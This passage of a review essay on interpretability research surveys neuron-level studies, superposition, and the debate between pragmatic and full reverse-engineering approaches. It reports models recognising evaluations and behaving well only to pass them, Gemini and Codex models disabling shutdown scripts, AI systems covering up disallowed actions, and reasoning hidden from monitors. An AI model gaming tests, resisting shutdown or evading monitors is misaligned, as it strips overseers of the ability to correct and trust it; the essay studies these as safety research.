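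Cammarata describes two ways to study a network. Researchers can look at its neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them and run experiments to test explanations. Or they can start from a list of features they think the network has and train a second model to extract them. Training that model requires a reconstruction objective, a loss that rewards it for reproducing the network's activations. In his account, the field began with the first method and fell back on the second because the neurons looked hopelessly tangled.

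Superposition would justify moving away from neurons as the unit of study. If a network puts unrelated features in the same neuron only because they rarely interfere, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so researchers learn almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron. They then have to separate the features before they can study anything. But if networks mostly don't combine unrelated features this way, researchers didn't need to keep designing better reconstruction objectives.

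### The evidence from image models

Both of the best-known examples come from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One is a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay. On this reading, the neuron detects one feature, and "cat faces or car fronts" describes the pictures in which that feature appeared. The neuron should then also respond to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars.

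The other example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in an unusual combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no second published circuit with this structure. That is weaker evidence, because few people kept looking for them after the field turned to dictionaries.

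His best evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret. He retrained the model using newer design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

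He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If networks use superposition because they run out of neurons, the neurons in the smaller versions should have combined more unrelated things instead.

This is a fair test of the superposition hypothesis, and the results count against it. But an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained also show that superposition can happen when features are rare enough, and language has many rare features.

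Neurons could be the wrong unit even without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for observed polysemanticity. Another is that the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). There are as many neurons as features, so there is no superposition, but each neuron's activation depends on both features.

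Something similar may happen in AlexNet, an even older image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, gave more complete and interpretable explanations than its neurons. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's architecture too, so the result is weak evidence about modern networks.

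### Recursive generalization

Neurons in modern language models still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something similar, then to something similar to that. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

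He checked this by retraining InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still gives messy late layers, and watching how the least legible neurons he could find changed during training. They had expanded to respond to related features in ways that made sense.

If neurons usually grow step by step, that helps anyone who wants short descriptions of them. Under superposition, a neuron's description is a list of unrelated items, but the history of a neuron that grew this way connects its items. A reader who knows that history can remember the items more easily and perhaps guess what else belongs on the list.

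With enough steps, a clever person can connect almost any two things after the fact. "Cat" leads to "pointed ears", then to "V shape", then to "car hood". For recursive generalization to be a real alternative to superposition, someone has to show that the neuron's response developed through those steps during training, as Cammarata did for the image model. That requires saved copies of the network from different stages of training, which companies often don't release.

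### How many neurons have one job

The neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, $g$ and $u$, and outputs

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u,$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first sum acts as a gate. If $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the activation is about 5.7, and if $u = -2$ it is about −5.7. If $g = -3$, the gate is nearly shut, and $u = 2$ gives only −0.28. Such a neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and the two signs can mean different things. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and counts poles instead of neurons.

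In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and they don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, the rater in Anthropic's study of a one-layer model gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

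Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Mistakes can also make neurons look worse than they are. The audit tool looked only at the preceding text, so it reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata doesn't want anyone to optimize the overall number, which he had removed from the essay and then restored because early reviewers felt lost without one.

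He also says that 97% of the neurons he has examined more closely aren't arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations in fairly small samples. That would include a neuron with three related jobs, which wouldn't count as having one job. The 97% is more relevant to the argument about superposition, and the 90% to how long a description of the network would have to be.

### Ablating, tracing and describing neurons

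In Goodfire's technical study, which followed in November, Tigges and colleagues listed three ways neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit of analysis. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, each might respond to too wide a range of inputs for a short description to cover, or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires. They tested all three possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

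The first test set all but the strongest activations at each token to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

A rise of 2.9% isn't obviously small. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, random masks raised the loss by 4.8%, which made the model only as good as the original had been after 27% of its training. The two models are very different, so that figure can't be used to convert the 2.9% rise into lost training compute. But Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on capabilities as modest, and reporting the equivalent loss of compute would help readers judge that.

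In the second test, Tigges and colleagues examined what each neuron does in circuits. They traced which earlier parts of the model drove a neuron on a given input and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar traces into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

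Counting a neuron's modes is less arbitrary than judging whether the texts it responds to are about one thing, but it measures something different. A neuron can respond to texts that seem unrelated and still have a single mode, if the model computes and uses the activation in the same way each time. Tigges and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, because whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends on what the observer counts as one concept. Some neurons are polysemantic even by this measure.

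For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This result is weaker than it sounds because random text is usually easy to rule out. If a neuron fired strongly in 1% of passages, and the judge misclassified 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest, about five out of six passages the judge picked from ordinary text would be false alarms.

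In a harder test, simulation, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement would undo. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would undo 0.008 of that, a typical description would undo about 0.006. The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture more than the examples they came from, although automated descriptions in general have weaknesses.

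Arora, Wu and colleagues went back to neurons before Goodfire did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), they reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and found circuits of about 100 neurons. Sparsity was the main reason to train a dictionary, so this result removes much of the reason to use one on MLP layers.

### What a neuron writes

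The work described so far starts from what makes a neuron fire. Two weeks after the Goodfire study, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows program, started instead from what a neuron outputs, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. An MLP neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a vector fixed by training. So a neuron can only add more or less of the same vector, however varied its inputs are.

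They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words a direction in an intermediate layer makes the model more likely to produce. It averages a table of gradients, like the one in Panickssery's proposal, over many positions in many texts.

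One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on questions about a password-cracking tool and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The J-lens shows that the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't include this connection, and a list of its inputs makes it look clearly polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier work had suggested instead that every layer uses its own coordinates, so researchers would have to learn a new code for each one. Finally, they found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of those neurons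 represent concepts related to the fact. A person can therefore read a fact from the neurons even though no single neuron stores it.

Reading the "John" neuron gives a clear explanation of why the model said "John", but predicting when the neuron will next add "John" still requires describing its inputs, which are as mixed as before. The model also needs other neurons to distinguish the apostle from the password cracker.

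The readings could be wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the J-lens average, and propose a version that mostly discards them. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a more basic problem. He trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four strengths. If a neuron's output vector behaved this way, it wouldn't have a single meaning, because its strength varies with the neuron's activation. But Hewitt deliberately looked for such a vector, so his result shows that this is possible, not that ordinary neurons behave this way.

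In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using neurons requires no extra training, yet they steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models.

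### The criticisms

The essay drew a lot of attention and quick criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) repeats three reactions reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the big picture.

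Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said that the work isn't a full solution and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The two November studies weaken Potts's objection somewhat, because they quantify much of what was a hunch in October, but they don't weaken Hilton's. It isn't clear how anyone would measure the 0.01% figure, but labeling a neuron is very different from understanding a computation that uses thousands of them, so Hilton could be right about the model even if Cammarata is right about 90% of the neurons.

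*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed challenge to the numbers. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model, so inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons a model has to keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The number rose by a factor of 1.4 in the Granite family and about 20 in Gemma 3.

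This matters a great deal for description length. The first and last rows of the table below follow from the other two. The last row assumes a code that treats every combination of neurons as equally likely, so a better code might need fewer bits.

| | Smallest Gemma 3 | Largest Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons in the model | 37,000 | 1.33 million |
| Share needed at each token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
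| Number needed at each token | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Bits to list them | 35,000 | 1.0 million |

The larger model uses a smaller share of its neurons, but the list that a reader would have to go through is almost 30 times longer. A single behavior may need far fewer neurons, like the circuits of about 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, but a list of everything the model uses at one token is much too long to read.

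inneratom-ai also found that the headline figure leaves something out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues didn't remove any of its neurons. Once these count, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same loss, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% suggests.

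The router may also account for some of the cleanness. A neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends there, so it can look selective because the router has already filtered its inputs. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has yet to run the same check on the model that Goodfire studied, whose router depends less on which token it receives. inneratom-ai has asked Goodfire for pushback and plans to test the 90% figure next.

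testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises both Goodfire pieces but asks how they fit the original purpose of the field. Researchers wanted to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in situations that nobody had expected, so it matters which texts they use to measure the neurons. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text might miss the rare input that makes it do something else. The texts that Goodfire's agents wrote go beyond the corpus, but the agents wrote them from the descriptions, so they are unlikely to find a job that the description leaves out.

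In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream instead, where the need for compression is much greater. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 MLP neurons write into a stream of only 768 numbers. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably isn't worthwhile. She also notes that VPD, the parameter decomposition method described earlier, found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. If she is right, people can read the MLP neurons directly but will still need something like a dictionary for the residual stream.

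### The same target with a different unit

The November study judges neurons by standards researchers already applied to dictionaries, namely whether few of them matter at a time and whether short descriptions predict them. So although Cammarata presents his approach as studying the network itself instead of a theory about it, the approach keeps most of the compression target and changes the unit being described. Goodfire also produced VPD, which looks for its units in the weights.

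Reading Qwen's own neurons avoids optimizing a decomposition. An autoencoder's code is sparse because a penalty forced it to be, so its sparsity is little evidence about the language model. Qwen's neurons were not trained to be interpretable, so if they turn out to be sparse and easy to describe, that is a finding about the model. It is also harder for researchers to fool themselves, because they can't adjust the neurons until they score well. They can still choose the thresholds, the definition of a mode and the wording of the descriptions.

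The drawback is that researchers can't adjust the neurons when they are the wrong units. If a model represents something with a combination of 50 neurons, each with a sensible description of its own, a list of those descriptions may leave it out. A dictionary or a parameter decomposition might find the combination. Using the neurons also doesn't provide modularity. Even with a million short descriptions of neurons, researchers still have to decide which groups of neurons to study as a unit before they can explain how the neurons work together.

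## Choosing research by practical use instead

Every approach described so far starts from an idea of what a good explanation looks like, such as a short list of components, a set of separate modules, a proof or a labeled neuron. Some researchers now think the work should instead start from a problem that matters for safety. They would try the simplest methods that might solve it and keep whatever works.

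In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the best-known case for choosing research by practical use. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would measure their work by its results on practical tasks. Nanda had led the work on modular addition, one of the clearest successes of reverse engineering. A few months before the announcement, Robert Wiblin of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours had reported Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team considers reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop.

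### A model that recognized its tests

Their main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing misalignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic got around this with a steering vector. To make one, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, in this case one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. If the activations are (5, 2) on the test-like prompt and (1, 2) on the other, the vector is (4, 0). If a new input produces activations of (6, 3), subtracting the vector gives (2, 3), which should make the model less inclined to treat that input as a test. When Lindsey's team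 subtracted such a vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nobody had to know how the model recognizes a test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that people can do important safety work with a very incomplete understanding of a model.

The result still depends on a claim about what the vector represents. If the vector also carried concepts related to misbehavior, it could have caused the misbehavior instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but says that researchers have to check for it. The 8% figure isn't enough to tell which happened, because misbehavior would rise in either case.

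### Why the DeepMind team gave up on complete reverse engineering

The team was disappointed by how little progress anyone, including themselves, had made. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how much error they left at a given sparsity. Some designs lowered the error, but nobody knew what that meant for how researchers could use the dictionary. When the team enlarged the dictionaries, the new entries captured concepts that had been part of the error, so the error wasn't just interference.

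They also list obstacles that have grown with the models. Today's models write long chains of reasoning, choose each word partly at random, and use tools over many turns. An account of how the network computes one word covers only a small part of that. Networks also compensate for parts removed during ablation. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output, and a backup part that normally adds nothing adds 4 when the first is missing. Removing the first part lowers the output by only 1, so that part looks far less important than it is.

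Meanwhile, models had started to do things that safety researchers had only theorized about, such as cheating on tasks or recognizing when they were being evaluated. These behaviors gave researchers practical problems to work on.

### Choosing a proxy task

A proxy task is an objective task on today's models that shows whether research is getting closer to a goal nobody can test directly yet. The goal usually concerns future models, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Researchers start from an idea of how their work could make AGI safer, pick a smaller goal along the way, called a North Star, and then look for a task that tracks it. If success on the task wouldn't convince them that they were closer to the goal, they need another task.

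| Long-term aim | North Star | Proxy task | How the task could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out how aligned future models are | Stop models from behaving differently in tests | Suppress test recognition in a current model | The method may cause misbehavior itself |
| Catch an AI that schemes against people | Identify hidden goals | Train a goal into a model and have other researchers find it | In one such game the researchers also had the training data, so a good text search could do much of the work |
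| Catch an AI that schemes against people | Detect deception | Detect lies in natural settings, such as about faked tests | It may be unclear whether the examples are really deception |

The last column matters because people who optimize hard for a proxy end up exploiting its quirks. In the team's example, a lie detector that only flags a model when it writes something like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

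A proxy task can also test understanding. Nanda and other researchers claimed that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request. If so, removing the direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which anyone can check. The DeepMind team wants predictions about behavior, like this one, and gives less credit to evidence stated only in terms of interpretability concepts, such as a claim that a dictionary entry is "causally meaningful".

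Once they have a task, researchers should first try the methods that take the least work. The team followed this rule when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a list of math problems, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a sentence saying that the shutdown came first, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

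### Curiosity with a deadline

The team still sees a place for research that starts from curiosity. It advises researchers to begin with something likely to matter, such as the reasoning of current models, and to explore freely for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks). After that, they should look for a task that confirms what they found. If they can't find one, they should usually drop the project or extend it only once.

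One project it supervised began by comparing a reasoning model with its base model. Their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The base model could also correct itself if someone supplied the "Wait", but it was bad at identifying when to do so. The researchers tested this with a task nobody had planned in advance. They let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

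Lindsey's team at Anthropic relies even more on curiosity. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The goal was to find out how often the model misbehaves, so trying to maximize the resulting misbehavior would have been a mistake. The DeepMind team thinks this style works for Lindsey's group because the group has good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

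### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey announced a similar change by Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what he calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

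One reason is that monitoring models by reading what they write is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

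Another reason is that people need explanations for models' misbehavior. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision. Anthropic also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. These needs would make practical work urgent even if full understanding were possible.

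Anthropic is keeping basic research on model cognition and how models generalize. This probably includes work on the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an intermediate layer makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that their improved version of the lens more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which could also help a monitor catch reasoning that the model doesn't write down. The lens describes what a layer represents without splitting it into components.

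The older plan was to work upwards from such components. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) compared features and circuits to the small veins in the body, and hoped that researchers would later find the equivalents of organs. The details would let them check any claim about the larger structures. But Olah noted that people studied heredity successfully before anyone knew about DNA, so a science of the larger structures doesn't have to wait for the details.

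Anthropic was still publishing work on the details in August 2026, and that work shows how much remains to be done. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. Many of these connections are misleading. For example, the strongest one from the token "IN" to an output increases the likelihood of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

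Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only 0.01, but about 99 million connections remained, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. With this set of features, a description that people could read like a program would be much longer than the model, though a better set might need fewer connections.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), four days after the DeepMind team's announcement. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture can be confusing or wrong. A programmer who opens a real debugger often discovers several false assumptions at once. A debugger-like view of a model would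 help most when different explanations predict the same behavior, as with an honest model and one that hides its scheming.

Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. If researchers know why a safety method works, they can better predict which changes would break it. Without that understanding, they are like someone who fixes software by switching settings until the problem goes away and can't tell when it will come back.

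Gao proposes two kinds of test in response to the complaint that progress on understanding is hard to measure. In one, researchers replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and check whether the model still performs well. In the other, called causal scrubbing, they swap activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker versions and make them stricter over time.

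A test can't rank methods if they all score zero on it. A weaker test can give partial scores, but the DeepMind team asked what such scores are worth. Goodfire's simulation test for single neurons is a weaker form of the first test, and it can at least separate good descriptions from bad ones.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares a circuit from 2022 with circuits in weight-sparse models. The 2022 circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the MLP layers. The weight-sparse models handle behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers trained the newer models to have simple circuits. Gao hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use what people learn from it to build an interpretable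 GPT-2.

One commenter thought full understanding was unattainable because models contain too much detail about the world for a person to hold in mind. Gao could instead ask only that a person be able to answer any particular question given enough time, but being certain of an answer would still require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model. If Gao asked only for more reliable answers than today's, the commenter didn't see why this would count as ambitious rather than pragmatic interpretability.

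Another commenter wanted deeper methods for a different reason. If researchers change the training whenever they see a signal of deception, training will favor models that don't set off the signal, including models that deceive people in ways it misses. Researchers who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly, and their understanding might be harder to evade than the signal.

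A third commenter added that an AI might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test. This is a serious problem for monitoring, but full understanding doesn't obviously solve it. The Alignment Research Center's comparison with scrambled programs suggests that someone reading the weights might not be able to decode the thoughts either.

Others are more hopeful about the goal itself. Cammarata thinks the outlook is far better than he had feared. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, though the company has a commercial interest in AI being interpretable.

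### Testing the pragmatic argument

The case against steering by a picture of the ideal explanation comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation is valuable for what people can do with it.
2. People can do a lot of important safety work with partial explanations.
3. Scores for how close an explanation is to the ideal don't show how useful it is.
4. Results on well-chosen tasks do show this.
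5. Therefore, tasks should decide which research continues.

Gao could accept the first premise, since the argument for full understanding also rests on what that understanding could be used for. Olah adds that the structure inside networks would be worth studying for its beauty alone. The work on Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini supports the second premise, although neither problem required telling a scheming model from an honest one.

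The third premise is partly a complaint that results are reported in bad units. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually made it predict about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The damage looked much smaller when reported as prediction loss. Gao largely agreed, and suggested also measuring how well people can explain when each dictionary entry is active. Nanda agreed in principle but said it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute.

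With better units, researchers could measure how much an explanation leaves out, but not whether the missing part matters. Suppose a mechanism for hiding mistakes affects one token in 100,000, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 1. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, so an explanation that misses the mechanism scores almost the same as one that includes it. Researchers could tell the two apart with a task about hidden mistakes, which is a strong argument for using tasks.

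The fourth premise is the weakest, because a method can pass a task on one model and fail on the next. After the DeepMind team fixed the shutdown problem in Gemini with one clear sentence, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that sentence. The DeepMind team guesses that models specialized for coding treat the script as a puzzle, but can't check because the models are closed. The team also recommended reading a model's written reasoning among the first things to try, but a year later Lindsey warned that this was becoming less reliable. This supports Gao's worry about shallow methods, though Lindsey responded by monitoring activations rather than returning to full reverse engineering.

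Olah had pointed out another way a good score can mislead. An image model may detect snouts, fur and eyes one layer before it detects dog heads. A simple classifier trained on the earlier layer would then find dog heads very accurately, wrongly suggesting that the model has already combined the parts at that layer. Similarly, a deception detector might rely on things that usually accompany deception and fail on a model where they don't.

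The pragmatic case shows that researchers misjudged progress towards one target, and that even an accurate score may not reveal what an explanation is good for, but it doesn't show that targets are useless. It also applies only to choosing among methods, not to coming up with them. Steering vectors are based on the idea that features are directions in activation space, which also led researchers to sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team found autoencoders disappointing for several tasks but useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model recognizes the name of a person it knows facts about.

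A critic commenting on the DeepMind team's post went further and argued that researchers can almost never predict how an important discovery will be used. Newton and Darwin couldn't have planned their work around its practical effects, let alone effects within ten years. Potts gives examples from AI in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. For instance, research on induction heads later helped people design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Successes like this are easy to remember, but they don't show how many curiosity-driven projects led nowhere. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

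### Letting targets propose and tasks select

Both sides could probably agree to develop methods with a conceptual target in mind and then choose among them by testing them on practical tasks. The DeepMind team says it would welcome a complex method from full reverse engineering if it verifiably worked. Gao wants good feedback from experiments, and the commenter who thought full understanding was unattainable still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue.

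Shone and Dunlap worked in roughly this way. They started from an idea about what neurons write, then tried neurons on safety tasks. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they helped with unlearning, which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Someone who selected methods only by their detection scores would have dropped neurons and missed their use in unlearning.

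The choice of tasks therefore guides much of the research that a target would otherwise guide, and agreeing on the general program doesn't settle that choice. The DeepMind team puts little trust in results from tiny models such as GPT-2 small, because the results may not carry over to the most capable models. Gao's plan starts with a model of about that size. Even if the plan would eventually succeed, it could go for years without helping on any task that uses current models, and researchers who drop methods without early results would then drop it. One of Gao's supporters considers an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

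Some problems may also have no suitable task yet. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers first need a clearer definition of circuits and computation in a network. A safety benchmark can't supply that definition, though a good definition might suggest new methods to test.

*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum reply to the DeepMind team, is more pessimistic about combining the two approaches. It argues that when there is one score for understanding and another for practical results, people end up working only on the practical results.

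 Anthropic's change of priorities fits this prediction, but the incidents that Lindsey describes would explain the change just as well.

Selecting methods partly by how they perform on later models would be fairer to both sides. Researchers could take two methods that work equally well on this year's model, only one of which has a mechanism that somebody has checked, and see which still works on next year's. If Gao is right, the method with the checked mechanism should keep working longer. So far Gao has supported this claim with analogies to software, not with such a comparison.

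## Whether a short description exists and whether it is unique

Gao's plan to make a whole model understandable assumes that a large network has a description people can follow. Most methods that search for short descriptions also assume this, and they tend to assume that there is one right description. The search will fail if no such description exists, and if there are many, researchers could find a neat explanation and never learn that a contradictory one fits just as well.

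### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that a short description exists. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A network's behavior also comes from countless weak interactions, so studying its parts may reveal little about the whole. People often can't explain their own decisions either, such as why they chose one parking spot over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a similarly complex network reasons in steps people can grasp.

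Their most specific argument compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago. An explanation short enough to grasp would therefore leave out the edge cases, where the risks often are.

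The point about edge cases fits the two-part code well. When a network's exceptions follow no pattern, Alice has to list them one by one, and a reader who skips the list won't know when the rule fails. The inference from a short description to a smaller model is weaker. A short program determines all of AlphaZero's weights, but using that program to play well requires repeating the training first.

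Requiring a description to fit in short-term memory also seems too strict. Nobody can keep an operating system's tens of millions of lines of code in mind, but programmers can still find out why it crashed by looking at one part at a time. Modularity could make a long description usable in the same way.

Some critics go further and suggest that advanced AI systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the fastest way to predict what they will do is to run them. A system can have a short description and still be irreducible in this sense. Rule 30, a program that updates a row of black and white cells, fits in eight bits, yet there seems to be no general shortcut for predicting its pattern after a million steps. An AI agent acting in the world could likewise be unpredictable in detail even if people understood each step it takes. They could still make coarser predictions, just as anyone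 can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will play.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis. The network that adds modulo 113 is a good example, but it only had to learn one simple thing. A language model also has to learn a huge number of facts, and researchers have tried to measure how many it can hold.

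### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so a token contains 11 bits of information and a string contains 704.

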